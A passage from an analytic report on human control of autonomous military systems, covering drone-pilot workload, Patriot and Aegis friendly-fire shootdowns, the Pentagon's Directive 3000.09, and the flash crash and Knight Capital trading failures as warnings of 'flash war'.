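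The Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. It chose six companies that may compete over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI began the first of two six-month rounds, and the service plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay a full licence fee only for software that proves useful in combat roles. A government-owned set of technical standards is supposed to let any supplier's program run on either drone, and in February 2026 the Air Force said it had already put government-owned software on both. This should keep prices down and let the service replace a poor program. But a pilot could also return from leave to find that new software has changed how a drone behaves, with no visible change to the aircraft.

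### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

The F-22 pilot directed one drone, while Kaminski had imagined four. The goal of about 1,000 CCAs assumed two for each of 500 fighters, as Kendall described in 2023. That assumption was made for budget planning and is weak evidence of how many drones a pilot can manage.

Researchers who study human-robot interaction estimate the limit with a quantity called fan-out:

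number of aircraft ≈ (time one can work unattended + time to instruct it) ÷ time to instruct it

If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and each instruction takes 15, one person can direct seven drones. A fighter pilot who can spare only half her attention can direct three. In combat the situation changes faster, and if each drone needs a new instruction after 15 seconds alone, she can direct only one. Better autonomy software lets each drone work alone for longer, so the number of drones a pilot can direct depends as much on the software and the combat situation as on the pilot.

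The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly, and in a fight they probably won't. Suppose four CCAs meet an enemy formation and all send requests to fire at once. If the pilot spends ten seconds on each request, she won't look at the last one for 30 seconds, and by then that drone's target will be 15 kilometres closer. She could approve all four together, but she wouldn't have examined any of them properly.

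Adding a second crew member is another way to reduce the pilot's workload. China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and analysts expect the officer in the back seat to direct drones. Joshua Campbell, a US Air Force major who studies Chinese air power, recommended in 2024 that his service consider the idea. However, it would put another person at risk, when the drones are supposed to reduce the risk to crews. Lockheed Martin expects AI to free pilots' attention for tactics, but its announcement of the X-62A flights includes no measure of workload.

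### Command in place of control

A pilot with several drones and little time will have to give broader orders and leave more to the software. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armed forces should adopt this as a principle. They want to replace "meaningful human control" of weapons, which diplomats and scholars have long debated, with "meaningful human command". By their definition, meaningful human control requires a human operator who directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. Under meaningful human command, a person sets the purpose and limits of a mission and the machine works out how to carry it out.

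Their argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces want AI largely because it can sense, decide and act faster than an opponent.
2. A person who supervises each action slows the machine to human speed.
3. Constant supervision also needs a constant radio link, which an enemy will attack.
4. Armies already have a way to act quickly without constant supervision. Under mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army, a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how.
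5. Commanders should therefore treat capable machines in much the same way.

In a fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded, and his commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with moderate cover. She instructs it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle slows down because it is kicking up dust, and notifies her that this adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, but the message asking her about it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and she approves once she hears of it.

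The argument is convincing for steering, where a person is plainly too slow, but weaker for the decision to fire. The paper's definition of control does not require remote steering, so a pilot who leaves the flying to software and approves each shot can still have control. In the example of the unknown aircraft, the pilot had about 70 seconds to give that approval. Speed becomes a reason to give up this control only when the opponent leaves her almost no time, and an air force could respond to that in other ways, such as using longer-range sensors.

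### The drone as a subordinate

Mission command works between people because they understand an order in roughly the same way. A lieutenant ordered to protect a tanker aircraft knows without being told that she should not chase a decoy for 100 kilometres. A program must have that limit built in or be trained on similar cases. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot understand as a person does, but argue that a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent is enough. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could meet the principle of shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues change this to a qualified "yes", citing recent advances in AI and their own fictional vehicle. Yet they also write that researchers have so far measured only the human's side of shared understanding and have not defined the machine's, so their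 "yes" is better read as a goal.

The example contains a misunderstanding of this kind. The commander asked the vehicle to notify her of a long detour and give a recommendation, but did not say whether it should wait for an answer. In the story, 5 percent is a limit on what the vehicle may do alone, but a reasonable listener could take it as a request for information. It is also unclear whether the earlier delay counts towards the 5 percent. A human driver might have asked about these points before leaving.

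A commander also relies on knowing roughly what a subordinate will do. Hepworth and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to predict an AI system's actions in every circumstance. They propose shaping its choices with built-in constraints and preferences, certifying it for particular missions, and having commanders train with it until they know its limits. Officers learn to trust each other this way, and it would probably help. But people can misread what they see in training. In the paper's example, a supply vehicle always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might believe it has bonded with him, when a quirk in its programming makes it favour a familiar radio beacon. Soldiers who believed it had bonded with him would badly mispredict what it would do if his beacon broke.

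A pilot's experience with one drone carries over to others running the same program, which is an advantage over human wingmen. But a decoy that fools one CCA may fool every other CCA in the formation. Changing software suppliers, which the Air Force has deliberately made easy, would also make much of a pilot's experience out of date.

Accountability is the hardest part of the comparison. A court can try a lieutenant who shoots down an airliner against orders, and that prospect gives her a reason to be careful, but nobody can punish a drone. Hepworth and colleagues answer that "a chain of responsibility is always present" because people decided to design, approve and deploy the machine. They say the commander remains accountable, and they would also assign some responsibility to the military unit as a whole.

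That reply shows that there will always be people to investigate, but not that any of them is to blame. Suppose a pilot gives a CCA a sensible order, the software misreads it in a way that no test revealed, and people die. If a human subordinate had misread the order, much of the blame could fall on that person. With software, either the pilot answers for an error she could not have foreseen, or the supplier, the testers and the unit each take a small share of the blame. An air force could reduce the problem by naming in advance who answers for the software's behaviour and who answers for the order. The rule that a person must approve each shot already does part of this, because it identifies someone who chose to fire.

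### When the radio link fails

Engineers and commanders have to choose beforehand how a drone will respond if it loses radio contact, whereas a human subordinate uses her judgement. The drone's basic options are to wait, return or continue on its last orders.

A drone that loses its link can circle until the link returns. This makes sense if the interruption is short, but the drone burns fuel, flies a predictable path and leaves a gap in the formation. Flying home avoids the mistakes it might make on its own, but gives the enemy an easy way to remove it from the fight. If the base is 600 kilometres away, a drone flying at 250 metres a second needs 40 minutes to get there and 40 to come back, so five minutes of jamming could leave the pilot without its help for 80 minutes.

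A drone that continues its mission after losing contact with the pilot is still useful, but its information becomes outdated. In ten minutes, another aircraft flying as fast as the drone can be 150 kilometres from its last known position, and the pilot may have changed the plan. If the drone still needs her permission to fire, it can search, jam radars or act as a decoy, but it cannot shoot down a fighter that is attacking her. If she gave permission in advance, it can shoot at the attacker, but it can also shoot at a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment has failed.

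Even when the pilot has given permission to fire at a particular target, it is unclear whether the uncrewed aircraft should still fire if the link fails before the shot. The target might turn away, or an airliner might fly into the area. An air force could make each permission expire after, say, 30 seconds, which would prevent some wrong shots but also some good ones.

When the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story loses contact, it continues with more freedom to act, which they describe as a failsafe. This is a good choice there because waiting could kill the wounded soldier, while a mistaken detour does little harm. With a missile, a mistaken action is often worse than waiting. Holding fire may lose a target, or even the fighter that the drone is protecting, but nobody can undo a mistaken shot. The case for continuing without contact is therefore stronger for flying, searching and jamming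 than for firing.

Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that uncrewed aircraft are vulnerable because they depend on communications links, and that crewed aircraft remain valuable because they can fight without those links. More autonomy would reduce that dependence, as Brent Sadler had noted of the Third Offset, but only by leaving more decisions to the machine. The Air Force has promised that a human operator will keep "command and control of the platform at all times". But while the link is down, the operator can't control the aircraft, and her command is limited to the orders she gave before losing contact.

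## Automated air defence and friendly fire

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have worked with weapons that can fire by themselves, so there is a combat record of how well people supervise them. Robert Work thought machines would probably have to make the decisions in missile defence, because people react too slowly. The record supports him when the target really is a missile. But American air defences have shot down friendly jets and an airliner, in some cases because people trusted the machine's output and in one because they misread it.

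### How many seconds a crew has

Iraq's Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes from launch to impact, and its Al Hussein six to seven, according to teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). A battery gets only part of that time, because its radar has to detect the missile first and its interceptor needs time to reach it:

time to decide = (detection range − range at the last useful launch) ÷ missile speed − time to classify

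In this invented example, a ballistic missile approaches at 1,500 metres a second, and the radar detects it 120 kilometres away, 80 seconds before impact. The battery has to destroy it at least 15 kilometres out. The interceptor takes 15 seconds to get there, while the missile covers 22.5 kilometres, so the battery must fire before the missile comes within 37.5 kilometres, which happens 55 seconds after detection. If the software needs 10 seconds to track and classify the object, the crew has 45 seconds left before it must fire.

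A practised operator could read the alert in 5 seconds, check the object's height, speed and identification signal in 15, ask headquarters about friendly aircraft in 20 and authorise the shot in 5, a total of 45 seconds. A late detection or a larger attack leaves too little time for all four steps.

| What is approaching | Time for the crew |
|---|---|
| One missile, detected at 120 km | 45 seconds |
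| One missile, detected at 60 km | 5 seconds |
| Ten missiles together, detected at 120 km | 4.5 seconds each |
| One aircraft at 250 metres a second, detected at 120 km | More than 6 minutes |

The last row matters for what happened in 2003. A crew usually has time to think about an aircraft, but if the software labels the aircraft as a missile, the crew acts as if it had only the time a missile would allow.

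### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

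An engineer at one of the contractors told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic firing came from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where almost every object on the radar would be hostile and letting one through could kill millions. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Early studies found its software "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use the automatic mode.

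In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so the Army turned to Patriot's automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, though outside scientists disputed them, and it kept using the automatic mode. Hawley urged caution in 1992 but, by his own account, did not persuade the Army. The Army then cut training for Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced soldiers.

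### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. The battery then fired.

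The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The Cove reports that the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the software classified it. The two figures may have different starting points.

The inquiry found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was far too broad. Programmers had based it on the many types in service worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land fitted the definition.

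A working transponder would still have prevented the shot. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so its crew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to read it, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have made them doubt the symbol.

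Training made the crew more likely to fire. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises concentrated on generic threats and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it.

CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed the transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This explanation is correct but incomplete, because a narrower definition in the software could also have prevented the shot.

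Accounts differ on who fired. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while according to the British summary, a crew decided to launch. If the British version is right, a person was in the loop by the usual definition, but nearly everything that person knew about the target came from the software's label.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready, but this safeguard failed on 2 April.

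Two US Navy F/A-18s were passing Karbala, in central Iraq, while returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all watching the same missile, according to CENTCOM's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

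There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile at the position of the false track and detected the F/A-18 instead. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

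The Washington Post's account differs slightly in that the command centre ordered the launch itself. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes CENTCOM's summary as saying that the centre broke procedure by ordering the battery "to launch status". The article is a weak source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report, but the quoted wording fits Hawley's version better.

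If the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report should have added little confidence, because two reports would be almost as likely to be wrong as one. If each radar independently produced a false missile track once in 1,000 hours, both would extremely rarely do so at the same time. The people at the command centre had no quick way to tell which was the case.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missiles after launch. White's father said the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach the jet. In that time the director would have had to notice that his order had caused a launch, realise the target was false and abort. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair, and CENTCOM said no disciplinary action was warranted.

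### Two aircraft in 41,000 flights

Patriot did the job the Army had automated it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused damage. These missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so Patriot could have done worse against a harder attack.

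Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But American batteries made only 11 engagements, so friendly aircraft were the target in 18 percent of them. As with the headset's false markers, that share was high because real targets were rare, with more than 4,000 coalition sorties for every missile that Patriot engaged.

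The board thought Patriot's "largely automatic" way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war. It reported that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

The board recommended more control for operators. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by forbidding Patriot units, after the second shooting, to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before such permission can. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

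The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each shot (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With this setting, bringing launchers to ready no longer allows the system to fire without that consent. Against the single missile in the earlier example, consenting takes a few of the crew's 45 seconds. Against ten at once, the operator would have little time to judge each shot before consenting.

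### Hours of boredom and a minute of panic

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could become vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Engagements were indeed rare in 2003. If all 40 American batteries had kept watch for the full 30 days, they would have had one engagement for every 2,600 hours of watching, so an operator on twelve-hour shifts would have waited more than 200 shifts for one, on average.

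People find it hard to keep watching closely when nothing happens, and each quiet hour gives them more reason to believe the system is working. They also lose track of the situation. When the alarm sounds, they have to work out which aircraft have gone out and which are due back, which an operator directing every step would already know, while also trying to understand why the software reached its conclusion. Hawley writes that such operators are slower to notice something abnormal and to take the right action. Their skills also decline over time. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

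The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol, queried the target and reacted within about a minute, as their training required, so inattention in the narrow sense does not explain the loss. An alarm can help a crew notice something, but it gives them no reason to doubt what they have noticed. Shorter shifts would probably not have helped these soldiers, who needed more information and more practice with false alarms.

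Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the problem to the system's design, in which engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the rest was or whether a person could do it. Igor Cherepinsky, who led work on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers who don't know how to program something "just hand the control back to the human being". This happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Their airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the surprised crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, killing 228 people.

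Cherepinsky wanted a computer that stays engaged throughout the flight and hands a task back only when the pilot is ready for it. This is sensible when the computer can safely carry on until then, but a Patriot battery with 45 seconds left has no time to wait for its operator to get ready.

Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its rules on human control. The Army's own board said Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley's main remedy is expertise. He wants crews to practise on difficult and misleading cases until they know when the software tends to fail, and to stay in the job for years. His team tried such a course with soldiers from a Patriot unit and judged the results positive. According to Armed Forces Journal, units then got the extra training equipment, but the Army did not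 adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving soldiers to new posts before they had mastered the work. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He gave no rate for them, so it is unclear how much the Army's changes had helped.

### The airliner and the *Vincennes*

More human control would not have been enough to prevent the worst of these mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks objects in the air and controls the weapons, showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting a military code.

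Rogers had a little under four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and he knew that Iranian F-14 fighters used the airport it had taken off from. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The military code may have come from another aircraft still on the ground there, because an operator had left his IFF equipment set to the airport's location.

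The display design on the *Vincennes* was partly at fault. The large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so he depended on what others read from smaller displays and called out. But the correct numbers were available. The *Vincennes* crew should have trusted their system more, while the crew that shot down the Tornado should have trusted theirs less, so general advice to trust automation more, or to trust it less, would have prevented only one of the two shootdowns. Both crews needed a second source of information that did not depend on the software's label or on what their crewmates expected to see.

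### The *Gettysburg* in the Red Sea

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Yemen's Houthi movement had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more of them. The two men in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

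Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the network that shares aircraft positions between ships and planes, was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF kept breaking down, and the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. They also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and that the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty.

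A crew that wrongly believes IFF is working overestimates the chance that a silent object is hostile. If the crew initially thinks the object is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and friendly aircraft fail to reply only 1 percent of the time, silence raises the chance that it is hostile to 99 percent. If faults stop half of all friendly replies, silence raises the chance to only 67 percent. The Patriot crew in Kuwait made a similar inference from the Tornado's silence.

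The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision to shoot wrong given the information he had, but accepted that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. After the first reports of friendly fire, an officer with the carrier group waited almost five minutes without ordering anyone to stop shooting. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of shared training, cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when they think a superior is wrong.

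Software also contributed, though that summary does not mention it. A Navy officer told reporters that the fault between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis problems. The published findings attribute the decision to fire to the captain, not to the automated system. The automation contributed by failing to identify friendly aircraft to the crew, and the sailors on duty did not notice the failure.

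Other incidents are harder to classify. CENTCOM announced on 2 March 2026 that three American F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that the pilots were safe. Within days, New Lines drew a lesson about automation from the incident in *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, before an inquiry could have established whether automation contributed to it.

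### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule for such weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in case of "urgent military need".

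Operator-supervised weapons do not need that special approval if they defend a crewed base or vessel against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select objects such as missiles as targets, but not people. The 2023 revision extended this exception to the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles. The exception closely follows Work's reasoning about missile defence, and the table of reaction times shows why the Pentagon wants it.

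The exception assumes that the weapon identifies its target correctly. In both 2003 shootings, Patriot's software mislabelled an aircraft as an incoming missile and then supplied the response to that false threat. An operator supervised both shots, and each was nominally a response to a time-critical attack. The directive's requirements for realistic testing, adequate training and displays that operators can readily understand address what went wrong more directly, and their value depends on how strictly the Pentagon enforces them.

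The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper, the US government defended this omission as deliberate, because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations. This is reasonable, since a fixed 30-second review would be too short for some targets and fatally long against a salvo. But the directive also sets no test for whether a supervisor has enough time, information or skill to intervene. Hawley had seen the same gap in an older requirement for "positive human control" of missile defences. In his experience, officials considered that requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

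Congress has focused on requiring the Pentagon to report what it does. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires notice to Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 added a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of any waiver. None of these acts sets a minimum amount of time or training for operators. The 2023 text of the directive was still in force in spring 2026.

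## Automated trading as a model and a warning for war

Each Patriot or Aegis crew supervised one machine, and the aircraft they shot down by mistake had no automated system firing back. If both sides in a war automate, their machines will react to each other. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, concedes that there is little historical evidence of what would happen then. Financial markets provide much more evidence, because rival trading programs already react to each other within thousandths of a second. Several writers on military AI have therefore turned to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

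### Who makes the comparison

Paul Scharre, the CNAS researcher who had worked with Robert Work, is probably the best-known of them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) treats the crash as a warning about complex automated systems that compete at speeds humans cannot match. He repeated the warning in Foreign Policy (2018), where he said a "flash war would be downright disastrous", and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity.

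Scharre, like Work, took centaur chess as his model. He used the title "Centaur Warfighting" for both a chapter of his 2016 report and a law journal article that year. But he concedes in a footnote that a person adds nothing to the computer, and may introduce errors, when a chess player has only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, which is far more time than a trading program has.

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton treat automated trading as both a model and a warning in *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Brown commands an Army battalion, and the other two have worked in finance. They expect AI to help commanders just as "algorithms revolutionized trading". They also argue that new safeguards after the crash strengthened American finance by reassuring investors. They therefore want armed forces to copy both the fast programs and the rules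 that stop them.

Work worried about the same danger but did not compare it to trading in his best-documented remarks. In May 2017 he told a conference that the Pentagon had never had enough AI systems working together "for us to be able to see what type of interactions we might have", according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear*. Four years later he told Axios that future battle networks would operate at "extremely high speed". The Axios reporter, not Work, added the warning that speed could make a conflict spin out of control.

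### How trading divides the work

In a large automated trade, people decide what to sell, how much and why, then choose a program and set its rules. The program splits the sale into thousands of small orders and times each one according to those rules.

The buyers are often high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within milliseconds. A typical program buys from someone in a hurry to sell, resells a moment later for slightly more, and is designed to keep its holdings small. The firm's staff write the program and limit how much it may risk, but they cannot look at individual trades. The exchange matches buyers with sellers and can halt trading for everyone.

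A trader is in the loop when she sets the strategy but not for each trade. This is close to the "meaningful human command" that Hepworth and colleagues proposed for uncrewed vehicles. Scharre is more skeptical of the supervision that remains, comparing the human supervisor to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway, who is really a passenger despite having a steering wheel.

The arrangement works on most days, but some of the reasons it works do not apply in war. Each trade is small, and a mistake usually costs only money. The firm can see from prices within seconds how it is doing, and it can test a new program against years of real trading records. An air force has no such records of fighting the enemy it is preparing for.

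### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions took no view on its conclusions.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and the main share indices had fallen by more than 4 percent. At 2:32 p.m. Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, according to Mother Jones (2010). The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, were futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Selling them protects someone who owns shares against a fall in their price.

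The program followed one rule, which ignored both price and time:

contracts to sell this minute = 9 percent of the contracts traded in the last minute

If the market traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If it traded 50,000, the program would aim to sell 4,500. This rule slowed sales when the market was quiet, but trading volume can rise without any new buyers who want to keep what they buy. When a high-frequency firm bought contracts from the program and sold them to another such firm, the resale added to the volume, and the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes. A sale of that size normally took about five hours, according to Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015).

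At first high-frequency traders and others absorbed the sales. Then the high-frequency firms, which avoid holding large positions, began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

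The most intense trading came between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when the high-frequency programs were rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves, in what the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 percent in those seconds.

A second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-Mini market paused trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can submit new orders, which the exchange matches against waiting sales. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices soon returned to normal, but FIA, the futures industry's association, reports that far fewer orders were waiting at each price than before.

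Individual shares were still in trouble after the pause. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving so strangely, and some shares had almost no buyers left. Some trades went through at a penny or less and others at $100,000, according to extracts from the staff report on TraderPlanet. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared (CNN Money (2010)). Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3 p.m. After the close, the exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the crash.

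Writers on war often exaggerate how fast the market fell in the Flash Crash. Scharre, Defense One and the essay by Brown and his co-authors all report a loss of 9 or 10 percent within minutes. According to the staff report's summary, copied in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the market fell more than 4 percent earlier in the day and then a further 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes, so the sudden drop was only a little more than half of the total.

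It is also not settled that runaway programs alone caused the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). The big sale was only about 1.3 percent of that day's trading in the contract. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre calls this kind of manipulation behavioural hacking, because it exploits the predictable behaviour of a rival's program. He concludes that several factors probably combined and that automated trading at least made the crash worse, which is enough for his argument. If manipulation did contribute, the case is more relevant to war, where deception is routine.

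### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was processing 212 small customer orders. It sent millions of orders over 45 minutes, and more than four million trades went through, according to the SEC's order against the firm. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second. By the time Knight stopped the program, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have, and it lost more than $460 million.

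The error began when Knight's staff installed new code on most of the servers that sent its orders but missed one. On that server, the new orders set off an old function that no longer worked properly. It kept sending orders because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the old function run on those as well.

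Knight had two chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them, according to the SEC's announcement. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so recipients had no particular reason to treat them as urgent. Knight also had a risk-monitoring tool, but it was not linked to the program that entered orders, so trading did not stop when the firm passed its own limits (Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*).

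Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Scharre's general account of automated systems explains why that rate matters. He measures a system's potential for damage by how much harm it can do before a person corrects it, which comes to roughly:

damage = mistaken actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops it

An automatic limit that stopped trading after one minute might have saved Knight about 98 percent of its loss.

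Knight had one bad program, while in 2010 the programs mostly did what their owners had told them to do. Defense One describes a simpler case of sound rules that combined badly, involving two booksellers on Amazon. One seller's program priced a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, at 1.27059 times the other's price. The other seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the first's, to be slightly cheaper. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by 1.27059 × 0.9983, or about 1.27. Starting from $100, the price would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. The actual price exceeded $23.6 million in April 2011.

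Knight could have found its fault by checking its own servers, and could have stopped the losses without outside help. The booksellers' spiral arose only from the interaction between their two programs, so neither seller could have found the fault by testing its own. An armed force needs good testing and an automatic cut-off to guard against a failure like Knight's. To guard against one like the booksellers', it also needs to know something about the other side's software, or have a way to stop that works without that knowledge.

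### The flash war argument

Some argue that automated military systems could start a flash war, in which they escalate against each other too fast for humans to intervene.

1. Rival forces automate because they believe the faster side will win.
2. Their systems interact in ways that neither side has predicted.
3. Each system's response provokes another from the opponent, and errors grow before people understand them.
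4. Nobody has the power to halt both sides, and neither side dares to stop first.
5. A minor incident could therefore become a war that no government chose.

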